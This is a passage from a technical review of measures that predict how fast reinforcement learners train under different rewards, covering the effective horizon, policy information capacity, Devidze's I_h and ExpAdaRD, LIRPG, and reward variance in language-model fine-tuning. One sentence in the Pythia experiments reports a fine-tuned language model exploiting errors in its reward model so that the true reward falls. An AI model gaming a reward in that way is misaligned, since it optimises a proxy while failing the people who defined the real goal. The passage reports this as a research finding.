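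| Score | PPO: correlation | PPO: typical error | DQN: correlation | DQN: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Effective planning window | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 12 |
| Scores that ignore the reward | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.9 |

The better score depends on the algorithm. For DQN, the effective horizon's correlation is only half that of the planning window, although Laidlaw and colleagues write that the effective horizon "does well for both algorithms". Averaged over the two algorithms, the planning window's correlation is slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.415. If the algorithm is known in advance, using the effective horizon for PPO and the planning window for DQN raises the average to 0.59.

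These correlations are uncertain. The 77 versions come from only 33 tasks, and the comparison leaves out any version where the learner failed with either the shaped or the original reward. The gap between the scores for PPO could be due to chance, though the larger gap for DQN is less likely to be. Leaving out the failures also removes the cases where shaping mattered most, because it determined whether the learner solved the task.

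A plausible reason for the reversal is that GORP, like REINFORCE, uses full returns, whereas W counts only rewards within the window. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, shaping shifts the returns of all action sequences from the same state by the same amount. GORP then makes the same choices with and without shaping, so H does not change. W changes because the potential adds information about later rewards to the window.

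In the three-state chain, shaping with the optimal values reduces W from 3 to 1 but leaves H unchanged. As the lower W implies, this shaping helps a Q-learner that starts from zero. It doesn't change REINFORCE's expected update, which is consistent with H. Reversing the sign of the potential also leaves H unchanged, although the Q-learner now earns more at first for staying in s1 or s2 than for moving on. PPO and DQN differ in the same direction. DQN bootstraps after a single reward, while PPO used λ = 0.95 in these experiments, which is much closer to using full returns.

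If correct shaping leaves H unchanged, the changes that H predicted in MiniGrid must have another source. Laidlaw and colleagues use a formula that adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) at every step and does not set the final potential to zero. With the distance potential, a random episode that runs out of time three cells from the goal therefore scores three points more than one that ends six cells away. This difference helps GORP choose good actions long before any random episode reaches the goal. But because the final potential is not set to zero, the usual guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies does not apply. With the door potential, for example, an agent can increase its return by opening an unnecessary door on the way to the goal.

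The method of calculation may also contribute. Laidlaw and colleagues compute an upper bound on H. One of their methods tightens this bound considerably for tasks with a goal, but it works only if every return is either zero or a single other value. Shaped returns take many values, so a shaped reward can get a worse score only because its bound is looser.

### Environments differ more than rewards do

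The scores predict differences between environments much better than differences between rewards, partly because changing the reward affected learning time much less than changing the environment did. Shaping typically changed PPO's learning time by a factor of only 1.3 and DQN's by 1.9, while PPO's learning time across the BRIDGE tasks ranged from 224 steps to more than a million. The shaping factors come from the last row of the MiniGrid table, which gives the typical error of a score that ignores the reward. Such a score always predicts no change, so its typical error is the typical size of the actual change.

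PPO and DQN typically differ by a factor of 2.3 on the same task. A difference of that size rarely changes the order of two environments when one takes a thousand times longer than the other. It can easily change the order of two rewards whose learning times differ by a factor of 1.3. (Part of the 2.3 is a general advantage of one algorithm on a task, which affects all rewards for that task alike and does not change their order.)

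Suppose the learning time of each of two algorithms is a difficulty common to both, multiplied by a random factor of its own. On a log10 scale, the common difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 between environments and 0.2 between rewards for one environment, and each algorithm's own factor has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the two algorithms' learning times is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80 across environments and 0.04/(0.04 + 0.25) = 0.14 across rewards. The correlation is lower across rewards only because the common difficulty varies less, since the algorithms differ from each other equally in both cases.

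This cannot fully explain the results of Booth and colleagues, because the rewards in Hungry Thirsty ranged from nearly useless to very good. Rewards for one task can also differ as much as environments do. In ROOM, the Q-learner's training time differed more than a thousandfold between the best reward and the original one. This kind of shaping helps a policy-gradient learner much less, so the range of difficulty among a set of rewards also depends on the learner.

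### Policy Information Capacity

*Policy Information Capacity* (2021) uses many random policies instead of one. Its score, PIC, is the mutual information between the return of an episode and the parameters θ of the policy that produced it:

PIC = entropy of the return − average entropy of the return for a fixed θ

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is high when returns vary widely over all the policies, and the second is low when each policy gets consistent returns. A high PIC therefore means that returns differ and the choice of policy explains the difference. The calculation needs no training, but it requires choosing a kind of policy and a distribution of θ, so the score can depend on the agent's network and how it is initialised.

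In the ten-step task, the policies are all 1,024 possible lists of actions, each equally likely. The task and the policies are deterministic, so the second term is zero. Under the sparse reward, only one list earns anything, and PIC is about 0.011 bits. Under the dense reward, half the lists earn 0, a quarter earn 1, an eighth earn 2, and so on, which gives a PIC of just under 2 bits. The delayed reward has the same PIC because it produces the same returns. PIC agrees with the effective horizon in all three cases.

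PIC has the same problem with shaping as the effective horizon. With γ = 1, a fixed starting state and a final potential of zero, potential-based shaping shifts every return by the same constant and leaves both entropies unchanged. PIC can compare shaped rewards only when the shaping changes the relative returns of different policies, for example when a bonus for progress remains in the total return. Even then, PIC doesn't measure whether the bonus favors better policies. Multiplying every reward by −1 makes the best policy the worst but leaves PIC unchanged, because the returns are still as varied and as predictable from the policy.

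A variant called POIC replaces the return with a variable that marks whether behaviour is optimal. This ties the score to success as defined by the training reward. If that reward defines the wrong task, POIC measures how much the choice of policy affects success at the wrong task.

### Replacing the random policy with a pretrained one

GORP does not have to finish its episodes with random actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also define the effective horizon for any other exploration policy, and the choice can matter far more than the reward. They prove a simple limit for tasks that pay 1 for reaching a goal and nothing else, which include all the unshaped MiniGrid tasks. Let p be the lowest probability, over all steps and all actions from which the goal is still within reach, that the exploration policy goes on to reach it. Looking one step ahead with ln(2T)/p episodes per action is then enough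 for GORP, so

H ≤ 1 + log_A( ln(2T) / p )

For the sparse ten-step task, a random policy has p = 1/512, and the formula gives 1,534 episodes per action. A policy that already picks the right action 90% of the time has p = 0.9⁹ = 0.39 and needs 8 episodes per action, while one that picks it 10% of the time has p = 10⁻⁹ and needs 3 billion. The reward and the environment are the same in all three cases. The effective horizon is a learner-specific score when its input is the learner's own starting policy.

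Laidlaw and colleagues tested this version by starting PPO from a pretrained policy in 82 of the BRIDGE tasks. For the Atari games they trained the policies to imitate human players, and for Procgen they trained them with PPO on 500 other levels. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much the new starting policy changed PPO's learning time. The planning window cannot predict any change because it does not depend on the policy. The number of episodes needed to try every action in every state does depend on the policy, but its predictions were very inaccurate.

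The test did not include DQN, and the theory suggests that a starting policy may affect the two kinds of learner differently. The effect depends on the largest value of 1/(A·π(a|s)), which is 1 for a random policy and grows as the policy's least likely action becomes less likely. If a policy with four actions gives one of them a probability of 1%, the value is 25. The proven limit for the policy-gradient version of GORP, which covers only k = 1, is multiplied by this value. The limit for the version that fits Q-values is multiplied by its k-th power, so in this example it is about 625 times higher when k = 2. To keep actions from becoming too unlikely, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the pretrained policies for varying their actions.

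## Scores defined relative to the learner's current policy

The effective horizon can take the learner's starting policy as an input, but it still measures how many samples GORP needs, and GORP learns differently from the learner. Devidze and colleagues base their scores on the learner's own update. I_L measures how well the learner's policy performs after one update on a candidate reward, and I_h estimates this without running the update.

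### From one update to a formula

The grade comes from a target policy π†, usually an optimal one. Let A†(s,a) be the advantage of an action under the true reward for an agent that otherwise follows π†, and let d†(s) be how often π† visits state s. The grade of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ d†(s) Σ π(a|s) A†(s,a)

where the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. If π† is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so the highest possible grade is 0. A policy earns it by choosing only optimal actions in the states that π† visits.

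The learner in the derivation is a simple policy-gradient method. It keeps a table with one number θ(s,a) for each state and action, and it chooses actions by applying softmax to these numbers. Let d(s) be how often the learner visits s, and let A_{R,h}(s,a) be the action's advantage under the candidate reward R when the learner counts only h rewards. One update with step size α adds

α d(s) π(a|s) A_{R,h}(s,a)

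to each entry. The effect of a small change in that entry on the grade is

∂J/∂θ(s,a) = d†(s) π(a|s) [ A†(s,a) − Ā†(s) ]

where Ā†(s) is the average of A† over the learner's own choices in s. For a small step, the improvement in the grade is the sum of the products of these two expressions. Leaving out α gives

I_h(R) = Σ d(s) d†(s) Σ π(a|s)² [ A†(s,a) − Ā†(s) ] A_{R,h}(s,a)

Devidze and colleagues derive the same formula by differentiating I_L with respect to the reward parameters. They assume that the gradient of the grade hardly changes during the update, so their derivation also requires a small step.

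The last two factors measure agreement, since their product is positive when R favours an action that is better than the learner's average choice or penalises one that is worse. The probability is squared because the learner updates an action's entry in proportion to how often it tries that action, and changing the entry of a rare action has little effect on the policy. An action with probability 0.01 therefore has a weight of 0.0001.

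Because of the two visit frequencies, a state counts only if both the learner and the target policy visit it. Suppose a learner often wanders into a room off the target's route. A reward that guides it back out gets almost no credit for doing so, although this may be the help the learner needs most.

The paper uses h inconsistently. Its general formula sums the rewards from step 0 to step h, h + 1 rewards in total, but its simplified formula for h = 1 includes only the immediate reward. In this report, h is the number of rewards summed, so I_1 uses only the immediate reward.

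### Three outputs, two of them correct

In a task with one state, the visit frequencies drop out of the formula, so it is easy to work by hand. Suppose a model can answer a prompt with one of three outputs, y1, y2 and y3. The first two are correct, so the true reward is (1, 1, 0). The two candidate training rewards are A = (1, 0, 0), which rewards only y1, and B = (0, 1, 0), which rewards only y2. A model that maximizes either A or B always answers correctly.

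The score I_1 is now the sum, over the three outputs, of π² times the centred true reward times the centred training reward. Centring means subtracting the average under the learner's policy. Let the learner's probabilities be (0.300, 0.001, 0.699), so its average true reward is 0.301.

| Output | π² | Centred true reward | Centred A | Centred B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.09 | 0.699 | 0.7 | −0.001 |
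| y2 | 0.000001 | 0.699 | −0.3 | 0.999 |
| y3 | 0.4886 | −0.301 | −0.3 | −0.001 |

Reward A scores 0.044 from making y1 more likely and 0.044 from making y3 less likely, for a total of about 0.088. Reward B scores about 0.000085. It rewards an output that the learner produces once in a thousand attempts, and it slightly discourages y1, which is also correct.

These scores agree well with the results of an actual update with α = 1. On average, training on A raises the true reward by 0.095, from 0.301 to 0.396, and training on B raises it by 0.000085.

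The scores are a less reliable guide to the whole of training. A's score is about 1,000 times B's, but a learner that follows the expected update in small steps of size α needs nearly 80 times as many updates on B as on A to reach a true reward of 0.9 (about 650/α compared with 8.4/α). The second ratio is smaller because I_1 measures only the first step, and training on B speeds up once y2 becomes more common.

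Swapping the first two probabilities changes the learner's policy to (0.001, 0.300, 0.699). B then scores 0.088 and A scores 0.000085. For a learner that gives all three outputs equal probability, A and B both score 1/27, or 0.037.

### Why a learner-agnostic score has to tie them

The names y1 and y2 are arbitrary. Swapping them leaves the environment (one state with three outputs) and the true reward (1, 1, 0) unchanged, but turns reward A into reward B. A score computed only from the reward, the true reward and the environment must therefore give A and B the same value, because its inputs differ only in the names.

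Breaking the tie by a convention, such as preferring the reward function that rewards the output listed first, would give the right order for the first learner and the wrong order for its mirror image. The two learners rank the pair in opposite orders, so τ between them is −1, and a single score's average agreement with them is at most (1 + τ)/2 = 0.

The argument applies to every learner-agnostic score, whatever its formula. It also holds within a single algorithm, since both learners use the same update rule and step size and differ only in their starting policies. The effective horizon, when it uses a random policy, must also give A and B the same score, because a random policy is equally likely to choose y1 and y2.

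However, the example is extreme because each reward ignores a correct output. Suppose the true reward (1, 1, 0) is added to the candidates. I_1 is linear in the reward and the true reward is the sum of A and B, so the true reward scores slightly higher than either of them for both learners. The learners then agree on two pairs out of three, which gives a τ of 0.33 and a ceiling of 0.67. A learner-agnostic score could still correctly rank the true reward first. It fails only on the order of A and B, which matters if the designer has no access to the true reward during training.

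### Designing the reward again as the learner changes

Devidze and colleagues use I_h in a design method called ExpAdaRD. A teacher who knows the task repeats a loop:

1. The teacher finds the reward with the highest I_h for the learner's current policy, among the rewards that satisfy certain constraints.
2. The learner updates its policy on this reward.
3. The teacher takes the new policy and goes back to the first step.

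One constraint protects the task by requiring that, for every action in every state, the target policy's advantage under the new reward be no higher than under the original reward. If the target policy is optimal, it stays optimal, and every policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original one. Other constraints keep the reward simple enough for people to read. Because I_h is linear in the reward, standard convex optimisation can find the best candidate quickly on a small task.

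The paper supports the loop with a theorem about a learner that looks only at immediate rewards. In each state, the learner picks the action with the highest reward, breaking ties at random. The teacher maximises I_1 and may choose any rewards between −R_max and R_max. The theorem states that the learner reaches the policy with the highest advantages in O(|A|) rounds, which is at most proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states.

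Suppose a state has four actions with advantages of 0, −1, −2 and −10. The learner starts by choosing uniformly, so the average advantage is −3.25. The teacher gives −R_max to the action at −10, which is below this average, and R_max to the other three, and the learner drops the action at −10. The average of the remaining three is −1, so the learner drops the action at −2 next, and the one at −1 in the third round.

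The proof has a small gap. Once the learner has dropped an action, that action has probability 0 and its reward no longer affects I_1. The proof's rule then assigns the action R_max, which would bring it back. The argument works if the theorem includes an extra rule that gives −R_max to dropped actions.

A more serious limitation is that this learner doesn't need an adaptive teacher. A fixed reward of R_max for the best action in each state and −R_max for the others would teach it the whole task in one round. The theorem shows that the loop reaches the right policy, but not that adapting the reward saves time. This is because I_1 is derived from a gradient learner, which improves when pushed towards every better-than-average action, whereas the learner in the theorem only needs the reward to identify the best action.

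### Tests on ROOM and LineK

The experiments use REINFORCE with a table of policy parameters. In the version of ROOM with a slip probability of 0.05, the grid is divided into nine 3-by-3 blocks and the goal cell. The designed reward may depend only on the action and on which of these parts the agent is in, so it consists of 40 numbers. LineK is the key-and-goal task from the EXPRD tests, here with a chain of separate positions and a slip probability of 0.1. A small decision tree groups its states, and states in the same group share the same rewards.

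Devidze and colleagues compared four kinds of reward: the original, one that satisfies the constraints without maximising any score, one from EXPRD (their earlier method, which ignores the learner's policy), and the changing rewards from ExpAdaRD. They averaged the results over 40 runs in ROOM and 30 in LineK.

They did this first for a learner that starts with random moves, then for a group of learners with five different starting policies. In ROOM, these policies choose a wrong action with probability 0.5 at various openings between rooms. In LineK, they do so with probability 0.7 in various states.

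Learning was fastest with ExpAdaRD in both tasks. In ROOM, its advantage was larger for the group with different starting policies, as one would expect if the gain comes from fitting the reward to the learner. EXPRD gives all five learners the same reward, even though they make their mistakes in different places.

Part of the gain could come simply from larger rewards. Devidze and colleagues observe that ExpAdaRD quickly assigns large rewards, which follows from the formula: doubling a reward doubles I_h, whereas EXPRD's criterion caps the credit for each lead. For REINFORCE with a fixed step size, larger rewards act like a larger step size, and none of the comparisons rescales the original reward or tunes the step size separately for each reward. Such a control would show how much of the speed comes from choosing the right actions to reward and how much from rewarding them more strongly.

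The tests also don't check whether I_h correctly ranks rewards from other sources. They show that maximising I_h produces good rewards, but there is no table of scores and learning times like the one for EXPRD.

In these small tasks, the teacher can work from a policy that is hundreds of episodes out of date, so it does not need to recompute the reward often. In the main experiments, the learner updated its policy every 2 episodes and the teacher updated the reward every 5. In extra tests, updating the reward only every 100 or 1,000 episodes reduced the variance between runs without affecting overall performance.

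Changing the reward during training can also make learning unstable, which Devidze and colleagues list as a limitation. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the rate of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved. REINFORCE is a favourable test case because it computes each update from recent returns. A Q-learner's table and PPO's critic contain values learned under earlier rewards, which are out of date after every change.

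### Does the score need to know the algorithm?

Devidze and colleagues write that I_h "doesn't require the knowledge of the learning algorithm" and works for learners with different planning depths. Calculating I_h does require only the learner's policy, the target policy, the environment and the two rewards. But the formula describes one update rule, and several of its features are wrong for other learners.

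The squared-probability weight suits a softmax learner, but not every learner. A policy that always chooses the same action in each state gets an I_h of 0 for every reward, because its only choice is also its average choice. This is correct for a softmax learner, since a policy gradient can't change a policy that never tries anything else. But if a Q-learner acts greedily with occasional random moves and has a step size of 1, a single lucky trial of y2 under reward B can make y2 its preferred output, even if it had almost never produced y2 before. The weight of 0.000001 in the table above therefore has no meaning for this learner.

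The linear dependence on scale is also specific to plain policy gradients. It does not hold for GRPO or for a Q-learner whose table starts at zero.

The choice of h matters most. If h is large enough to cover the whole episode, A_{R,h} is the ordinary advantage of the learner's policy. Potential-based shaping leaves this advantage unchanged, provided that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, so all the shaped versions of a reward get the same I_h. Equal scores are correct for REINFORCE, because shaping doesn't change its expected update either. With h = 1 the shaped versions get different scores, which is appropriate for a learner that compares only immediate rewards.

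The table shows how large the effect is in the three-state chain, giving I_h for the original reward and for the reward shaped with the optimal values. Here the learner goes right or stays with equal probability, the target policy always goes right, and later visits to a state are discounted.

| Learner's policy | h | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.5 everywhere | 1 | 0.0123 | 0.0041 |
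| The same, but 0.9 in s3 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0029 |
| Either of these | unlimited | same as shaped | same as original |

For the first policy, I_1 is three times as high for the original reward as for the shaped reward, even though an agent that looks only at immediate rewards can never learn what to do in s1 or s2 from the original reward. The reward of 1 for leaving s3 is ten times the largest shaped reward, so it produces the biggest improvement in a single update. Once the learner goes right 90% of the time in s3, it has little left to gain there, and I_1 is three times as high for the shaped reward. The score for the first policy ranks the rewards correctly for the next update but not for the rest of training, so a designer who computed it only at the start and kept the higher-scoring reward would make a poor choice.

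Choosing h therefore describes the learner, as choosing the list of horizons did in EXPRD. This is nearly explicit in the paper's appendix, which recommends summing I_h over several values of h to design rewards for different types of learners. Such a sum is a compromise between learners, and the ceiling on a single ranking applies to it if the learners disagree.

In the experiments, the chosen h didn't match the learner, because Devidze and colleagues maximised I_1 but REINFORCE uses full returns. The good results support I_1 as a practical guide, since rewards designed for a short-sighted learner also helped one that isn't short-sighted. They are not evidence that the same rewards would suit Q-learning or PPO, because the study trained no other algorithm. Its five learners differ only in starting policy, like the two learners in the three-output example.

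### The need for a target policy

To compute I_h, the teacher needs the target policy's advantages, which usually means having solved the task already. But Devidze and colleagues note that their theorem also holds for a weaker target, as long as choosing the action with the highest advantage under that target gives a nearly optimal policy.

When a task has several optimal policies, the choice of target policy can affect which rewards are allowed. In the three-output example, I_1 is the same whether the target policy always gives y1 or always gives y2, but the constraint that protects the task differs. If the target always gives y2, the constraint rules out reward A, because A rewards y1 more than y2. The learner with the policy (0.300, 0.001, 0.699) then can't be given A, which suits it better than B, although the true reward is still allowed and works about as well as A.

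In his thesis, Devidze describes a second method, ExploRS, that does not use a target policy. It replaces A† with the learner's own advantage under the true reward, and d† with the learner's own visit frequencies. The derivation uses the same softmax update, which Devidze calls a surrogate for the real algorithm. Because the formula needs only samples of the agent's behaviour, he considers it suitable for any reinforcement-learning agent.

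Without a teacher, the method has nothing to work with until the agent finds some true reward, because all the advantages are 0 until then. ExploRS therefore adds a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. Devidze analyses a chain in which the agent starts in the middle and the only reward is n₁ steps to the right, with n₂ states to the left. For a simplified learner that updates values from successive estimates, he compares the number of steps needed to learn an optimal policy:

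| Additions to the true reward | Steps needed | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | 524,288 or more |
| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | 524,288 or more |
| Exploration bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | 62 or fewer |

The learned reward is useless by itself here, but it cuts the time by a factor of 20 when the agent also explores. So the value of a reward based on the learner's own advantages depends on how the learner explores, which isn't an input to the formula.

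Devidze's experiments on this kind of chain use both REINFORCE and Q-learning. But ExploRS builds the rewards from the agent's behaviour during training, so the two algorithms learn from different rewards. The experiments can show that the method works with each algorithm, but not whether a reward that suits one would suit the other.

### Differentiating through the real update

I_h replaces the learner's update with a simplified one. Other methods keep the learner's own update and calculate how a change in the reward would change the update's result. This derivative is called a meta-gradient. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses it in a method called LIRPG.

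In LIRPG, the agent trains on the true reward plus a bonus from a neural network with parameters η. Each round has two steps. First, the agent updates its policy parameters from θ to θ' by a policy gradient on the combined reward. Then the method changes η to improve the true reward of the new policy, using the chain rule:

∇_η J = ∇_θ' J · ∇_η θ'

The first factor is how the new policy parameters affect the true reward, and the second is how the bonus affects those parameters. The second is easy to calculate because the update is a sum of rewards multiplied by known quantities. Estimating the first would normally require a new episode with the new policy. To save data, the method reuses the old episode and reweights its actions by how much more or less likely they are under the new policy.

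LIRPG has the same two-level structure as I_L, with an inner update and an outer test. However, it uses the training agent's own update and measures success by that agent's returns, so it doesn't require anyone to choose h or supply a target policy. It gives a direction for adjusting one reward rather than a formula for comparing several. It also needs a differentiable update, which Devidze points out limits it to policy-gradient agents. Like ExploRS without the bonus, it learns nothing until the agent finds some true reward.

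Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG with A2C on 15 Atari games. Agents with the learned bonus did better than plain A2C on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine. The comparison somewhat favors the bonus, because the results are from the best of up to 24 bonus settings for each game, while plain A2C kept its default settings. They also tested LIRPG with PPO on five simulated robots that received the true reward only once every 20 steps, without tuning the settings for each robot. The bonus helped with four robots and made learning worse with the fifth, Ant.

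The PPO agents also trained on the bonus alone. Compared with training on both the bonus and the true reward, they did about as well on three of the five robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned bonus therefore contains most of what these agents need to learn the task. But the bonus changes along with the agent throughout training, and Zheng and colleagues didn't train a second agent on the finished version. As in the optimal reward problem, the aim is to find the best reward for one agent, so nothing in the method favours rewards that work for others.

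*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) applies the two-level idea to existing shaping rewards written by a designer. The agent trains on r(s,a) + z(s,a)f(s,a), where r is the true reward, f is the shaping reward and z is a learned weight. The method adjusts z to maximise the true reward that the trained policy earns. In states where the shaping reward misleads the agent, a weight near zero removes most of its effect. The weight thus measures how useful the shaping reward is for each state and action, and it depends on the policy the agent has learned so far.

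All of these methods except the last evaluate a reward by the effect of roughly one update, which favours quick gains like the one from s3 in the chain. In their lifetime experiments, Zheng and colleagues instead traced a reward's effect through several updates and from many random starting policies. Those rewards had to work well on average across learners, while LIRPG and ExpAdaRD can tailor rewards to the behaviour of a single learner.

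## Reward variance in language-model fine-tuning

I_h is impractical to compute in real fine-tuning because a language model has far too many possible outputs to calculate a target policy's advantages over them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, a simpler learner-specific quantity that requires only a sample of the model's outputs and their rewards. The paper uses it to explain why the reward model that agrees best with human preferences does not always train the best language model.

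### Accuracy and variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks as the true reward does. For a prompt x, a reward model r and a true reward r*,

accuracy = P[ sign(r(x,y) − r(x,y')) = sign(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')) ]

where the pair y, y' comes from some chosen collection of outputs. Reward variance is

variance = E[ (r(x,y) − r̄)² ] = ½ E[ (r(x,y) − r(x,y'))² ]

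Here y and y' are independent samples from the language model itself, and r̄ is the average reward of its outputs.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while variance depends on the size of the gaps between them, so neither determines the other. Suppose a language model gives three outputs with equal probability, and their true rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 has an accuracy of 1 and a variance of 0.00007. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.5 and 0 has an accuracy of 0 and a variance of 0.167.

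Accuracy on a fixed list of pairs is learner-agnostic. Variance is learner-specific because it weights each output by how often the language model being fine-tuned produces it. But variance does not depend on the true reward, so reversing the sign of every reward leaves it unchanged. It also depends on scale, since multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the variance by c².

### A lower limit on training time

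Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues concerns the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by some amount γ. The result holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true reward:

time ≥ C × (average variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is measured on the training reward under the starting policy. Time means the number of updates multiplied by the step size. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit rises by a factor of 10.

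The proof starts from the gradient, which is an average over outputs. Each output contributes its reward minus the mean reward, multiplied by a direction in parameter space. Razin and colleagues split the outputs into those whose reward is within a distance c of the mean and those farther away. The near outputs contribute at most an amount proportional to c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the far outputs have a total probability of at most variance/c², which limits their contribution proportionally. Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes both limits proportional to that cube root, so the gradient is small when the variance is low.

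The rest of the proof shows that a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly, because the reward variance rises slowly while it is low. The parameters and output probabilities therefore stay near their starting values for a long time.

The theorem covers language models that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps. Its constant C has a factor of 8L² in the denominator, where L is the maximum output length. This factor is about 2.1 million for the 512 tokens allowed in the experiments, so the formula cannot predict an actual training time. C also depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and a large increase in that response during training could offset low variance.

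For a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every output, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger lower limit on training time, with an exponent of −1/2 on the variance. In the three-output example, rewards A and B have variances of 0.21 and 0.001. The limit gives minimum times of 1.1 and 16 to reach a true reward of 0.9, while the actual times are 8.4 and 650. It ranks the two rewards correctly but understates the difference between them. It guarantees slow training when variance is low, but not fast training when variance is high.

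### Accurate but slow, inaccurate but fast

Theorem 2 compares two reward models used to train the same starting policy. Training with the first, which ranks every pair of outputs correctly, can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. Training with the second, which ranks almost every pair incorrectly, raises the true reward in a time proportional to 1/π(y⁺), where π(y⁺) is the starting policy's probability of producing some good output y⁺.

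Razin and colleagues' accurate reward ranks all the outputs correctly but keeps their rewards within a range of width 1/T. The variance is then at most 1/T², so the training time needed is at least proportional to T, which can be arbitrarily large. The inaccurate reward gives 1 to y⁺ and much lower rewards to all other outputs, in reverse order. With 1,000 possible outputs, it can correctly rank only the 999 pairs that include y⁺, out of 499,500, which is an accuracy of 0.2%. Training still works because the large gap in reward between y⁺ and the other outputs steadily raises the probability of y⁺.

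A general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad. The theorem relies on a weak form of slowness, which could be removed by multiplying the squeezed rewards by T or using a larger step size. Razin and colleagues note that the accurate reward can instead give a high value to an output that the starting policy almost never produces. Rescaling helps less then, because the model rarely generates the output that carries the information.

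Theorem 3 uses rare outputs to show that the better of two rewards can depend on the starting policy. The construction has two good outputs, y₁ and y₂. One reward gives +1 to y₁ and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for y₂. Policies in one family produce y₁ with at least some fixed probability c and y₂ with probability at most 1/T². In the other family, these bounds are swapped. All the policies start with the same expected true reward.

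Each reward then trains one family of policies in a time that does not depend on T, but takes time at least proportional to T to train the other. This extends the example with rewards A and B, and its consequence for learner-agnostic scores, to whole families of policies.

Theorems 2 and 3 assume tabular policies and exact gradients. In a tabular policy, learning that one answer is good has no direct effect on the parameters of similar answers. A neural network generalises, so rewarding a rare answer might also raise the probability of a similar, more common one. The assumption of exact gradients, however, understates how slowly a real learner would improve under slow rewards, because a real learner gets no information about an output until it samples it.

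### Six reward models for Pythia-2.8B

To test these results, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward, so they could measure accuracy and progress without human judges. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of prompts with on-policy pairs (pairs of Pythia's own outputs), which ranged from 0% to 100%. The remaining prompts had off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback.

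They also constructed a sixth reward by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserves the ranking of outputs for each prompt but removes nearly all the reward variance on that half.

| Training reward | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
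| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Constructed, low variance | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

Before training, Razin and colleagues scaled each reward to have a total variance of 1 over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. The table gives the average variance within a prompt, which is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between outputs to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts. RLOO, the training method here, learns nothing from these because it compares each output only with others for the same prompt. Differences between prompts account for about three quarters of the variance in the true reward.

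Training ran for six epochs, with two outputs per prompt and three runs per reward. The table shows how each property correlates with the gains after one epoch, which in this software is half a pass through the prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Training-reward gain (Pearson) | True-reward gain (Pearson) | True-reward gain (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.714 |
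| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 | 0.828 |

Reward variance predicts progress on the training reward almost perfectly. The best predictor of progress on the true reward is the average of variance and accuracy (on-policy and off-policy together), which makes sense because fast progress on a misleading reward does little to improve the true reward.

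These correlations must come from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the constructed one, because the published Spearman values are possible only with six data points. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

Most of the separation between variance and accuracy also comes from the constructed model. The five trained models fall in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so the two properties predict the same ranking. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy therefore depends on including the constructed model, which has perfect accuracy and hardly any variance on half of its prompts.

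Only one ranking of the six models fits all the Spearman correlations. After one epoch, the true reward had risen most with the 50% model, followed by 75%, 100%, 25%, the constructed model and 0%. The constructed model therefore raised the true reward more slowly than four of the five trained models. It was faster than the 0% model, which was the least accurate trained model on Pythia's own outputs but had nearly three times the constructed model's variance. Without the constructed model, the Spearman correlation with the true-reward gain is 0.6 for both variance and on-policy accuracy.

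In the first couple of epochs, training on some of the reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains levelled off sooner than with the true reward, and the true reward could even fall as the language model exploited errors in the reward model. Accurate reward models tended to achieve a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

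Four further versions of the experiment used Pythia-1B. The table gives Pearson correlations with the true-reward gain after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
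| Pythia-1B, another way of scaling rewards | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

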